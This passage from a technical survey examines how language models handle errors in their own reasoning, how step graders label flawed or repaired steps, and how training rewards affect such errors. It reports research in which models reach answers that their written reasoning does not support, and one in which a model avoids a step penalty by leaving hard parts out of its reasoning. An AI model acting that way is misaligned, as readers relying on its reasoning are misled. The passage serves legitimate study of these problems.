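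### Recovery that the reasoning does not mention

In the experiments by Phan and colleagues described earlier, R1-Distill models often gave the right answer even after an inserted arithmetic error had made the result of their reasoning wrong. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. In the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning, the inserted error 3 + 4 = 6 leads to 10 eggs left and earnings of 20 dollars. The final answer gives 3 + 4 = 7, 9 eggs left and earnings of 18 dollars, without mentioning the error.

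Phan and colleagues attribute this to a hidden ability to detect errors. The model might instead remember the answer from its training data, or ignore its reasoning and solve the problem again. They ran several variants of the experiment to test these explanations. The table gives the share of problems that the model answered correctly even though its reasoning never corrected the error.

| Variant | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B |
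|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 55% | 77% | 74% |
| New problems with the same structure | 69% | 71% | 72% |
| Question hidden from the model | 41% | 62% | 67% |
| Answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" | 32% | 55% | 63% |
| Reasoning stopped right after the error | 67% | 78% | 80% |

The new problems largely rule out memorised answers, but the other variants leave open the possibility that the model solves the problem again. With the question hidden, the reasoning still contains the numbers 3, 4 and 16, so the model can add 3 and 4 again. Recovery was also at least as common when the reasoning stopped right after the error, as one would expect if the models solve these easy problems while writing the answer. In either case the error does not change the answer, but anyone who reads only the reasoning will expect the answer to be 20 dollars.

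Phan and colleagues then looked for a pattern of activations responsible for the recovery. They averaged the activations in answers that had recovered from an error, subtracted the average for ordinary correct answers, and called the difference a critique vector. Adding this vector while Qwen3-4B worked on problems with inserted errors raised accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

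The vector might capture the presence of faulty reasoning rather than recovery from it, because the two sets of answers differ in both respects. Phan and colleagues applied a classifier trained on the same contrast to answers that had not recovered, and it labelled 64% to 68% of them as recovered. They consider this close to chance, but the classifier almost never gives that label to answers that follow correct reasoning, so it seems to respond partly to the faulty reasoning itself. A second classifier, trained only on runs with inserted errors, still distinguished recovered from unrecovered answers well. This is better evidence for a signal of recovery, although one group of answers was right and the other wrong, and that difference may itself affect the activations.

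Even a vector that reliably raises accuracy after an error may do so by improving reasoning in general. A control is to apply it to chains without errors and subtract:

effect on the error = gain on flawed chains − gain on clean chains.

If a vector raises accuracy from 40% to 60% on flawed chains and from 70% to 80% on clean ones, only 10 of the 20 points are specific to the flawed chains. The comparison is uninformative when accuracy on the clean chains is close to 100%, because it can barely rise.

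Phan and colleagues tested the critique vector on ordinary problems, where most of its effects were small. It raised R1-32B's accuracy on the MATH-500 competition problems from 94.3% to 95.0% and lowered R1-14B's on GSM8K from 71.3% to 70.3%. Qwen3-4B gained the most, rising from 46.7% to 53.3% on AIME 2025 and from 57.7% to 62.9% on GSM8K, so part of the vector's benefit may be general. It is unclear how large that part is, because the AIME gain is only two problems out of 30, and the same model solves about 96% of GSM8K problems in another of their tests. As a further control, they steered with the model's internal representation of the word "wrong". This had only small and inconsistent effects, so the critique vector does more than introduce the idea of an error.

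### A target that is still within reach

A repair can return a chain of reasoning to a workable path without producing the right answer, because the model may go wrong again. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, built the ChainSearch task to measure these two outcomes separately. It is based on the Countdown numbers game, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model can return to an earlier position when it abandons an attempt.

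Suppose the numbers are 2, 3 and 10 and the target is 23. Adding 2 and 3 leaves 5 and 10, which cannot make 23. Multiplying 2 by 10 leaves 3 and 20, so the model can still reach the target by adding them, but misses it if it multiplies them. Reachability is the chance of success for a perfect player who never backtracks, so it is always 0 or 1. *V(s)* is the model's own chance of success, which can be low when the target is reachable, and high when it is unreachable if the model usually backtracks.

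It is easy to misjudge whether a target can still be reached. Nwadike and colleagues give an example with the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425. They state that after 6 × 75 = 450 the model cannot reach the target without going back, but it can, because 50 ÷ 10 = 5, 5 × 3 = 15, 15 + 10 = 25, and 450 − 25 = 425. The mistake may affect only this example, but reachability labels are reliable only if a program checks every possible continuation.

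The distinction also applies to agents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* looks for a loss of reachability, placing the decisive step at the first database change after which even the correct actions could no longer produce the required result. Canale and Soulis instead test whether the original agent succeeds after the repair, which depends on the agent's ability as well as the damage.

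Nwadike and colleagues trained a small, 3-million-parameter model that solved 71% of its test problems. Probes on its activations predicted whether a chain would end in a right answer. The probes ranked a successful chain above a failed one clearly more often than chance early on, and about 94% of the time by the end. The researchers then tried to improve the model's reasoning by steering it with three kinds of vector: the probe's own weights, the difference between average activations in right and wrong chains, and a vector optimised to make right answers more likely.

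No kind of vector consistently improved either the next position's reachability or the final answer. In one of the best results, steering with the difference in averages corrected 5 of 256 answers and spoiled 4 others. Steering with the probe's weights at all 22 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, corrected 3 and spoiled 7. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse. Jia and Mu's attempts to steer a much larger model away from errors, described earlier, were no more reliable.

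The vector corrected 5 answers but spoiled 4, so reporting only the corrections would make the repair look successful. The net gain was 1 answer in 256, or 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +3. This rules out a large improvement from the vector, but not a small one.

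## How step graders label repaired and harmless errors

Repair experiments take too much compute to run on every step of a training run, so developers use step graders instead. Whether a grader penalises harmless errors depends largely on the rule used to label its training data, and current rules produce different labels even for a very short chain of reasoning.

### Four ways to mark one chain

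Suppose a model answers the question about the pens in six steps. It miscounts, builds on the miscount, corrects it, and adds a false remark that it never uses. The table gives each step's label under four rules. The rollout success rates are invented.

| Step | Bad from the first error on | Truth of the step | Success rate of rollouts | Good again after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are 3 boxes of 12 pens. | good | good | 0.90 | good |
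| 3 × 12 = 24. | bad | bad | 0.20 | bad |
| 24 × 2 = 48. | bad | good | 0.15 | bad |
| No, 3 × 12 = 36. | bad | good | 0.92 | good |
| Ballpoint pens date from the 1700s. | bad | bad | 0.92 | bad |
| 36 × 2 = 72, more than 50, so yes. | bad | good | 1.00 | good |

The first rule marks five of the six steps wrong, including the correction and the valid calculation at the end. The second rule accepts 24 × 2 = 48 because the equation is true, even though it gives the wrong bill. The fourth rule rejects that step because it builds on the miscount. Rollouts give the false remark the same high score as the correction before it, because the remark doesn't affect the answer.

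Even with the same labels, whether a developer accepts a solution with a repaired error also depends on how they combine the step scores. Suppose a grader gives one repaired error 0.1 and five other steps 0.95 each. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, gives the solution 0.08. Averaging them gives 0.81, and using only the last step's score gives 0.95.

### Bad from the first error on

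Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, state the first rule formally. They label the text up to each step instead of the step alone. If *y*(*t*) is 1 when the first *t* steps contain an error and 0 when they don't, then

*y*(*t* + 1) ≥ *y*(*t*),

so a chain can never become sound again. Their reason is that later steps inherit the error, which leaves the correctness of each later step ill-defined. This is reasonable for a chain that never revises anything, and their main analysis covers only such chains.

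Jia and colleagues train their grader without step labels, using only whether the final answer was right. The grader estimates the chance of an error at each point, then combines the estimates into a score for the whole chain, using a weighted average that favours the highest ones. In their main setting, estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 give a score of 0.52, compared with 0.37 for a plain average. Training moves the score towards 1 if the answer was wrong and towards 0 if it was right.

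This procedure assumes that a chain with a right answer contains no errors. When a chain contains the slip to 34 but still answers "yes", training lowers the estimate for every step, including the false multiplication. So a grader meant to apply the strictest of the four rules learns to accept errors that don't change the answer. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that right answers reached through flawed reasoning violate their assumption. When they instead labelled whole chains by whether human annotators had found any error, their method nearly matched a grader trained on a label for every step.

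### Good again after a correction

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, designed the fourth rule for long chains in which models correct themselves. Graders trained in the usual way see every step of a right solution, but a wrong solution only up to its first error. They therefore see few examples of a model recovering. Yang and colleagues add two rules for the steps that follow an error:

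- *Error propagation*: a step is incorrect if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it or starting a new approach.
- *Error cessation*: a step is correct if it corrects the earlier error or starts a new approach that contains no error.

To show the need for these rules, they tested three existing graders on two sets of solutions with right answers. One set had no errors, and the other had errors that the model corrected.

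| Grader | Error-free solutions accepted | Self-corrected solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Math-Shepherd was trained on rollout labels, which should penalise repaired errors only lightly, yet it penalised them the most of the three graders. The models that produced its rollouts may have rarely corrected themselves, in which case false steps would usually have led to wrong answers. Self-corrected solutions are probably also longer and less like the graders' training data, which could explain part of the gap.

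Yang and colleagues included their two rules in their instructions to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and used its labels to train a 7-billion-parameter grader. Human annotators accepted 96% of o1's labels, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. The new grader had an F1 score of 0.83 at recognising correct steps, while the best older grader scored 0.77. F1 combines the share of accepted steps that are correct with the share of correct steps that the grader accepts. The published figures imply that a grader that accepted every step would score up to 0.76, almost as high as the best older grader. The comparison favours the new grader because o1 also helped label the test solutions.

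Labelling every step helps less with choosing solutions. Yang and colleagues had graders pick the best of 64 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. Graders trained on labels for all steps picked a correct solution 79.2% of the time, compared with 78.0% for graders trained on labels only up to the first error, a difference of six problems. Training on more solutions labelled only up to the first error closed the gap, so on these problems the extra labels mainly reduced the number of training solutions needed.

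After the slip to 24, the rule marks steps as good again from the correction onward. The slip to 34 is absorbed but never corrected, so the rule marks the bill of 68 dollars and the final "yes" as incorrect because both build on an error. Yang and colleagues score a solution by its last step, so a solution with the harmless slip to 34 should get a low score, while one that made the dangerous slip to 24 and repaired it should get a high one.

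### Why rollouts reward false steps and punish true ones

Labels from rollouts are popular because they need no annotators. A developer can use the success rate itself as the label or, as is common, call a step good if at least one of several rollouts reaches the right answer. The second version is very generous to errors that a model sometimes repairs. With eight rollouts and a success rate of 0.20, the slip to 24 gets a good label with probability

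1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83.

When the rest of a problem is hard, a true step can get a bad label because of mistakes the model makes later. If the model finishes correctly only 5% of the time after a true step, there is a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that all eight rollouts fail and the step is labelled bad.

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, observed the second problem in a simple test. Llama-3-8B had to calculate 3*x*, then 2*y*, then 3*x* + 2*y* for numbers up to 100,000. Most of its errors came in the final addition, especially when one number was large and the other small. But only about 7% of rollouts from the first step and 6% from the second reached the right answer. An error detector based on this success rate flagged 86% of the correct steps as errors.

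The labels also depend on which model generates the rollouts. Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions twice, once with each of two models fine-tuned on the same data. The two sets of labels matched on only 79% of the steps, and less often in longer solutions.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats both problems as noise and corrects them in two stages. In the first, a language model reads each successful rollout and checks whether the rollout explicitly corrects the step being graded. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. Suppose two of eight rollouts after the slip to 24 reach the right answer, both by correcting the count to 36. The number of successes then drops from two to zero, and the step's label changes from good to bad.

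This filter catches only repairs that the text mentions. After the slip to 34, most rollouts reach "yes" without correcting anything, and one such rollout is enough for a good label, so the false step keeps its label. An unused remark also keeps its good label, and so does an error from which the model recovers silently, as in the experiments by Phan and colleagues.

The second stage deals mainly with true steps that have wrong labels. Xie and colleagues train a grader on the filtered labels and use it to score the same steps. They don't use a judge at this stage, because a later failure is no evidence that the earlier step was false. Where the grader's score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label. For example, a true step labelled 0 that the grader scores at 0.8 is relabelled 0.8. They then retrain the grader and repeat the process, using thresholds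 of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in turn. The method works only if the grader is usually right when its score differs this much from the label, since otherwise retraining would reinforce its mistakes.

Xie and colleagues tested the graders on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which Zheng and colleagues marked the first errors. F1 here combines the share of flawed solutions in which the grader finds the exact first error with the share of error-free solutions it accepts. The last column gives the accuracy, averaged over four problem sets, when each grader picks one of eight solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model.

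| Training labels | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy of the chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Rollouts with explicit repairs discounted | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| The same, revised by the grader | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Both stages clearly help the grader find false steps, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on about twelve times as many samples, scores 73.5. The grader also gets better at choosing solutions, but only enough to match majority voting, which reaches 75.8% without a grader.

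The two worked examples are less convincing than the averages. In one, the grader trained on raw rollouts gives 89 out of 100 to the false claim that 481 is prime (it is 13 × 37), and the final grader gives it 36. But that solution ends in a wrong answer, so the example doesn't show rollouts rewarding an error that was later repaired. In the other, the score for a correct conversion from base 3 rises from 40 to 91 after the first stage alone. That stage can only change good labels to bad ones, so it can't have directly corrected a bad label on a correct step.

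Xie and colleagues call these labels noisy because their aim is to find out whether a step is true, which shouldn't depend on the model that continues from it. Setlur and colleagues want to reward progress, so this dependence is part of what they intend to measure.

### Credit for information about the answer

Ton and colleagues avoid rollouts by training a second model to predict the right answer directly from an unfinished chain. A step earns credit if it makes the right answer easier to predict:

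information gain = log *P*(right answer | chain including the step) − log *P*(right answer | chain before the step).

In their theory, once a model reaches a required operation that it never learned, neither that step nor any later one adds information about the right answer, so the average gain is zero whatever answer the model gives. In the arithmetic test, the average gains for the three steps were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.03, correctly identifying the addition as the faulty step. When a threshold was applied to single steps, the measure flagged only 2% of correct steps but missed about half of the wrong ones.

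Real errors follow the theory less closely. On PRM800K, the collection of labelled solutions from Lightman and colleagues, the average gain was 0.168 for steps people had marked positive, 0.058 for negative steps and −0.011 for neutral ones. Negative steps therefore earned more credit than neutral ones, many of which were valid but unhelpful. A wrong step may still provide information about the answer, for instance if it uses the right method but contains a miscalculation. In a test with equal numbers of positive and negative steps and no neutral ones, the measure classified 74% of steps correctly but wrongly flagged 37% of the correct ones as errors.

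The pens example shows why the measure doesn't always separate true steps from false ones. If the second model's predictions matched the success rates used earlier, writing 36 would score log(0.92/0.90) = 0.02 and writing 34 would score log(0.88/0.90) = −0.02. Writing 24 would score −1.50, and correcting it to 36 would score 1.53. The error and its correction total 0.02, the same as writing 36 at once, so a model gains nothing by making an error and then correcting it. It could gain under a rule that adds up only good marks, because the correction would earn one.

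### Checking only the final argument

A grader can also judge only the argument that remains at the end. In *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a language model first summarises a long chain, keeping the steps that lead to the answer and dropping failed attempts, repeated calculations and assumptions that were later rejected. A verifier then looks for the first error in the summary. Its instructions say that a step counts as correct if a later revision properly fixes it, and that a right solution passes if at least one of its approaches is sound, but they don't allow guesses without proof. In the six-step chain, only the boxes, the corrected count and the final calculation should remain, so the solution would pass.

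Absorbed errors are harder to classify. The slip to 34 is part of the argument, so a faithful summary includes it. But Wu and colleagues told the experts who labelled their training data not to mark a flawed step as an error if two or three sentences could easily fix it. Their verifier might therefore accept the slip, as the lenient marker would.

The method depends on the quality of the summary. Models that reason in long chains usually end with their own short solution, but Wu and colleagues found that these solutions omitted crucial steps, so they had another model write new summaries for the training data. A summariser could also introduce an error or silently correct one, and the verifier would then judge an argument that the original model never made.

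### How many flagged steps are real errors

When a grader flags a step in a solution with a right answer, the step may contain a harmless error, or the grader may be wrong. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), researchers checked by hand the first flagged step in each of 90 such solutions, written by Llama-3.1-70B. The grader, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had reasoned about each step separately before judging it.

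Of the 90 flagged steps, 40 (44%) contained a real error, either a false claim or an unjustified one. The other 50 were sound or contained no reasoning. The solution ignored the error in 32 of the 40 cases and explicitly corrected it in at most 8. One solution, for example, looked for the line through the two points where two circles meet, and stated that the origin was not one of these points, although both circles pass through it.

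The verifier that reads summaries did better in a similar check. Wu and colleagues ran it eight times on each of 674,000 mathematical solutions from a training set that other developers had filtered only by final answer. It reported an error in at least six of the eight runs for 53,700 solutions, or 8%. Experts read 50 of these and found real errors in 43. Of the other seven, one was not a mathematics problem and six were correct solutions, two of which the verifier had rejected because their summaries left gaps. In 19 of the 43, the model had changed the problem or added a false condition. Wu and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the solutions in the whole set contain real errors.

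The difference between 44% and 86% doesn't show that summaries make graders more accurate. The second verifier was larger, was trained on expert labels and needed six votes out of eight, and the solutions came from a different model.

### Which rule suits which use

The slip to 34 shows most clearly how the rules differ, because nobody corrects it and the answer is still right.

| Rule | What it measures | Treatment of the slip to 34 | Suitable use |
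|---|---|---|---|
| Bad from the first error on | Whether the text so far is free of errors | Fails the slip and every later step | Finding where a proof without revisions first goes wrong |
| Truth of each step | Whether each statement is true | Fails only the slip | Chains that students or other AI systems will read |
| Success rate of rollouts | Expected success of one particular model | Passes it | Choosing which unfinished solution to continue |
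| Information gain | How much a step helps to predict the right answer | Gives it almost no credit or penalty | Finding the kind of operation at which a model fails |
| Good again after a correction | Soundness of the current line of argument | Fails the slip and the steps built on it | Judging long chains in which the model revises its work |
| Check of a summary | Soundness of the final argument | Fails it, unless the grader excuses easily fixed slips | Removing badly argued solutions from training data |

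A grader can be good at guiding a search for right answers and bad at checking proofs. Rollout labels suit the search, because a false step matters there only if the model fails to recover from it. They are the wrong choice for checking a proof, because a step that a reader should reject can still get full marks.

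## Training experiments that penalise or tolerate flawed steps

Developers can use a grader's scores to choose among finished solutions or to train the model that writes them, but only training can change how often the model makes errors.

### Early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K by having it imitate the best of its own attempts. They picked the best in one of three ways: by the final answer, by a grader trained on final answers, or by a grader trained on human step labels. Annotators then read 200 right answers from each resulting model. For the results in the table, a grader also chose each model's final solution from 96 samples.

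| Starting model | How training picked attempts | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with five examples | Final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Prompted with five examples | Grader trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Grader trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
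| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Grader trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Uesato and colleagues contrast the 12.4% with the 3.8% and conclude that sound reasoning requires feedback on steps, or a grader that imitates it. But those two models also had different starting points. Among the three models that began by imitating human solutions, how attempts were picked made almost no difference. The grader that chose the final solutions mattered more. For a fine-tuned model trained on final answers, the share with a false step was 3.7% in the table, where the grader chose the solutions, and 12.1% when a majority vote chose them. All these shares are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 22.8% if one was enough.

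Lightman and colleagues used graders only to choose among a model's solutions, not to train the model. Their large step grader chose a correct solution for 78.2% of a set of competition problems. In a smaller experiment, they trained two graders to judge whole solutions. Both learned from the same solutions, but one used labels from checking the final answer and the other used labels from the large step grader. The second was noticeably better, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to how its labels treated right answers with incorrect reasoning. Labelling such solutions as correct can therefore make a grader worse at finding right answers.

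### FAPO: a penalty that depends on the competition

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how flawed positives, which are right answers reached through unreliable reasoning, affect a model during reinforcement learning. They used Qwen3-32B to check right answers from three models, and it flagged unreliable reasoning in 20% to 40% of the answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its right answers stayed at about 30%.

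Ding and colleagues then gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 improved more slowly at first but ended significantly higher than with the outcome reward. They conclude that flawed positives are useful early in training, when the model rarely produces a sound solution, and harmful later.

Their method, FAPO, therefore uses a milder penalty:

- 1 for a right answer in which the grader finds no flaw,
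- 1 − λ for a right answer in which it finds one,
- −1 for a wrong answer.

By default λ is 1, so a flawed positive earns 0. The effect of that 0 depends on the model's other attempts at the same problem, because the training algorithm converts each reward into a relative score:

relative score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and solutions with negative scores less likely. Suppose that early in training the model makes eight attempts at a problem, of which one is sound, two are flawed positives and five are wrong. With λ = 1, these earn rewards of 1, 0 and −1 respectively, so the average reward is (1 + 0 − 5)/8 = −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. A flawed positive scores (0 + 0.5)/0.71 = +0.71, so training makes it more likely. Suppose that later five attempts are sound, two are flawed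 positives and one is wrong. The average is now +0.5 and a flawed positive scores −0.71, so training makes it less likely. The table compares this with an outcome reward and with treating flawed positives as wrong.

| Group of eight | Reward for a flawed positive | Sound | Flawed positive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | 1 (outcome reward) | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
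| | 0 (FAPO) | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| | −1 (same as wrong) | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Later: 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | 1 (outcome reward) | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| | 0 (FAPO) | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| | −1 (same as wrong) | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |

FAPO starts to discourage flawed positives in a group when the ratio of sound to wrong solutions exceeds 2/λ − 1. With λ = 1, this happens as soon as sound solutions outnumber wrong ones. Developers don't need to schedule the change, and it comes earlier for easy problems than for hard ones.

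The penalty is strongest on problems that the model always solves. If all eight attempts reach the right answer but two contain flawed steps, an outcome reward provides no training signal, because every attempt gets the same reward. Under FAPO, the two flawed attempts score −1.73. If the grader wrongly marked them as flawed, training strongly discourages two sound solutions.

### What the penalty achieved

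Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with and without the penalty. The accuracies were:

| Test | Outcome reward | FAPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 85.0% | 91.6% |
| MATH | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.6% | 33.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 51.0% | 53.1% |
| Average | 51.0% | 54.8% |

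FAPO's gains are modest but appear on every test, including the tests in programming and science, although all the training problems were mathematical. The method added less than 20% to the training time.

It is less certain how much the reasoning improved. The share of right answers that Qwen3-32B judged to have flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024, from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025 and from 45.7% to 42.0% on GPQA-Diamond. But Qwen3-32B had also labelled the training data for FAPO's grader, so the model trained with FAPO may partly have learned to avoid what Qwen3-32B marks as flawed. People who checked 60 right answers from each model found flaws in 15 from the model trained with the outcome reward and 9 from the one trained with FAPO. That difference is in the same direction but could easily be due to chance.

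The results also don't show that the mild penalty is better than a severe one. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 with the outcome reward. Ding and colleagues tested three penalties, which by the paper's formula gave flawed positives rewards of 1/3, 0 and −1/3, and the model scored 34.6, 36.8 and 39.6 respectively. The most severe of the three did best, and the comparison did not include a reward of −1.

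### Graders that punish trivial faults

Penalising flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, requires a grader that can recognise them. Ding and colleagues tested existing models on human-labelled solutions from ProcessBench that had correct final answers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 97.9% of the flawed positives, but only 69.4% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. Many models gave too much weight to minor or unnecessary points such as unsimplified fractions. Writing 12/36 instead of 1/3 does not make a step false or the argument invalid, so penalising it only teaches the model a style.

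Ding and colleagues therefore trained this model further as a grader. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. When the grader correctly identified a flawed positive, they subtracted the distance between the step it named and the labelled step, divided by the number of steps. For example, if the error is at step 4 of 10 and the grader names step 7, the reward is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. After training, the grader caught 91.4% of the flawed positives, and 87.5% of its flags were right. Training with this grader also gave better final accuracy than training with the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the grader, so the accuracy of the flags matters as well as the decision to penalise.

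In another experiment, Ding and colleagues used a more detailed reward, based on the share of steps before the first detected error. The model learned to write only steps in which it had very high confidence, and its accuracy improved at first and then stalled. A model can thus avoid a penalty for false steps by leaving out the difficult parts of its reasoning, which makes the chain less useful to a reader even if every remaining statement is true.

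### Step-KTO: most of the improvement came without step feedback

In *Step-KTO*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained models with feedback on individual steps as well as on the final answer. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct compared each step with a reference solution and labelled it correct or incorrect. Training then made correct steps more likely and incorrect steps less likely, regardless of the final answer. Most experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained for three rounds on its own solutions. For comparison, they also trained the same model with KTO, which uses feedback only on final answers.

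Another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, looked for errors in right answers to the 500 problems of MATH-500:

| | Flawed share, answer feedback only | Flawed share, answer and step feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| After round 1 | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| After round 2 | 22.6% | 20.8% |
| After round 3 | 21.1% | 19.9% |

Answer feedback alone lowered the share of right answers reached through flawed steps from 27.3% to 21.1%. With both answer and step feedback, the share was 19.9%. The difference of 1.2 percentage points is too small to be reliable. The models solved 60.6% and 63.2% of the problems, respectively, so the shares correspond to about 64 and 63 such answers. Reliably detecting a true difference of 1.2 points would take about 18,000 right answers from each model.

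The gain in accuracy is also small on MATH-500. On AMC 2023, the model with step feedback solved 47.5% of the problems and the other model solved 35.0%, but the test has only 40 problems, so the difference is five problems. On AIME 2024, both models solved 16.7%.

Flawed positives became rarer under answer feedback in Lin and colleagues' study but not in Ding and colleagues'. The two studies used different models, training methods, judges and problems. Lin and colleagues measured the flawed share on a fixed test, while Ding and colleagues tracked it in the solutions written during training. The share may therefore fall without step feedback in some settings, so an experiment on step feedback needs a comparison model trained on answers alone.

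### Double-rollout training rewards reliable solutions

A developer can also penalise bad reasoning without judging whether any step is true. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, cut each solution after 90% of its reasoning and let the model finish it eight times. They replace the original reward with the share of the eight endings that are right, so a solution with a right answer gets only 0.25 if two of its endings are right, and one with a wrong answer gets 0.75 if six are. When a wrong solution gets a positive relative score, they train on one of its right endings instead, so the model doesn't learn the wrong answer.

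The method targets guesses. On hard problems, when a short solution had reached the right answer, new endings were right only about 74% of the time on average.

Qian and colleagues trained two models with about 30 billion parameters. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME exams.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Double rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 89.3% | 90.8% | 93.8% |
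| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 87.8% | 90.3% | 91.4% |

For each method, Qian and colleagues reported the version of the model that scored best on these same papers, so all the accuracies after training are somewhat too high. The effect of training also depended on where they cut the reasoning. When they kept 25% or less, training made the Nemotron model worse, because the endings then mostly reflected how hard the problem was. When they kept 99%, most of the benefit disappeared, because the text often already contained the answer.

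This reward tolerates most of the errors that an error-finding grader would penalise. The slip to 34 in the pens example isn't penalised, because the model still ends with "yes", and neither is the slip to 24 if the model corrects it before the cut. But the eigenvalue count that rests on a false symmetry could also earn full marks. Because the method scores how reliable the reasoning is, it can reward invalid reasoning and penalise sound reasoning.

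### Interventional step credit rewards influential steps

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, instead score steps by how much they influence the model's answer. They measure the influence of a step as follows:

1. They show the model the chain up to the step and have it answer at once.
2. They train a copy of the model to be less likely to write the step at that point, while limiting changes to its behaviour elsewhere.
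3. They measure how much this changes the copy's confidence in the same answer, given the same text.

The credit is the size of the change in the answer's average log-probability per token. If the intervention changes the average from −0.2 to −0.9, the credit is 0.7. A change from −0.9 to −0.2 gives the same credit, so the credit doesn't show whether a step helps or harms. It is calculated from whatever answer the model gave, without using the correct answer.

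Measuring the influence of every step in a training run would take too much computation, so Li and colleagues labelled 1,000 chains and trained a smaller model to predict which steps belong to the most influential 40%. They combined its predictions with a reward that favours short correct answers. When a correct solution has a positive relative score, its low-influence steps receive only part of the encouragement (half for the 7-billion-parameter model). When a correct solution has a negative relative score because it is too long, training discourages only its low-influence steps. All steps in a wrong solution receive the same negative score.

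This is close to the opposite of penalising influential errors. An influential false step can receive full credit if the model later repairs it, while a step with no influence loses some credit whether it is true or false. This suits Li and colleagues' aim of shortening chains of reasoning. On six mathematics tests, their method raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average accuracy from 69.4% to 73.9% and cut its token use from 6,557 to 2,491. An earlier method with a similar length reward but no step credit reached 73.7% with 4,233 tokens. The step credit therefore seems to have removed text while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. A separate grader rated the steps as more valid than those of one rival method on most of the tests, so the shorter chains were not obviously less sound.

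### Training on mistakes followed by corrections

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems in which each step calculates one quantity from earlier ones. The usual mistake on such problems is to start calculating a quantity before the quantities it depends on are known. They deliberately inserted this mistake at random into the training solutions, each time followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then a correct step.

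At the highest error rate, each step in the training solutions had a 50% chance of starting with a mistake. The model trained on them solved 94% of one set of problems harder than any in training, compared with 78% for a model trained on flawless solutions. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so the one trained on mistakes had trained on fewer problems.

The model rarely imitated the mistakes in its training data. At an error rate of 20%, it went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Ye and colleagues explain that each particular mistake remains unlikely. Suppose a step has two valid choices and eight invalid ones, and half of the training examples contain a mistake there. Each valid choice then has a probability of 25% and each invalid one only about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely option makes no mistake. Excluding the mistakes from what the model learned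 to predict made almost no difference to accuracy, which averaged 97.7% with the exclusion and 97.5% without it.

This is good evidence that training can tolerate errors if the text corrects them at once, but weak evidence about errors that stay in the solution. The inserted mistakes were also random, whereas a real model tends to repeat the same ones. If a model writes 3 × 12 = 24 nine times in ten, training on its own chains could reinforce the mistake even when a correction follows.

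Ye and colleagues also tried to teach error correction to a model already trained only on flawless solutions. Adjusting a small number of parameters did not significantly improve accuracy, and retraining all of them required about as much data as training from scratch. They conclude that corrections belong in the initial training data. In Tsui's experiment, however, fine-tuning on a few thousand corrected errors removed most of the blind spot described earlier. Those models had already been trained on ordinary text, which probably contained some corrections.

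### Can answers alone teach good steps?

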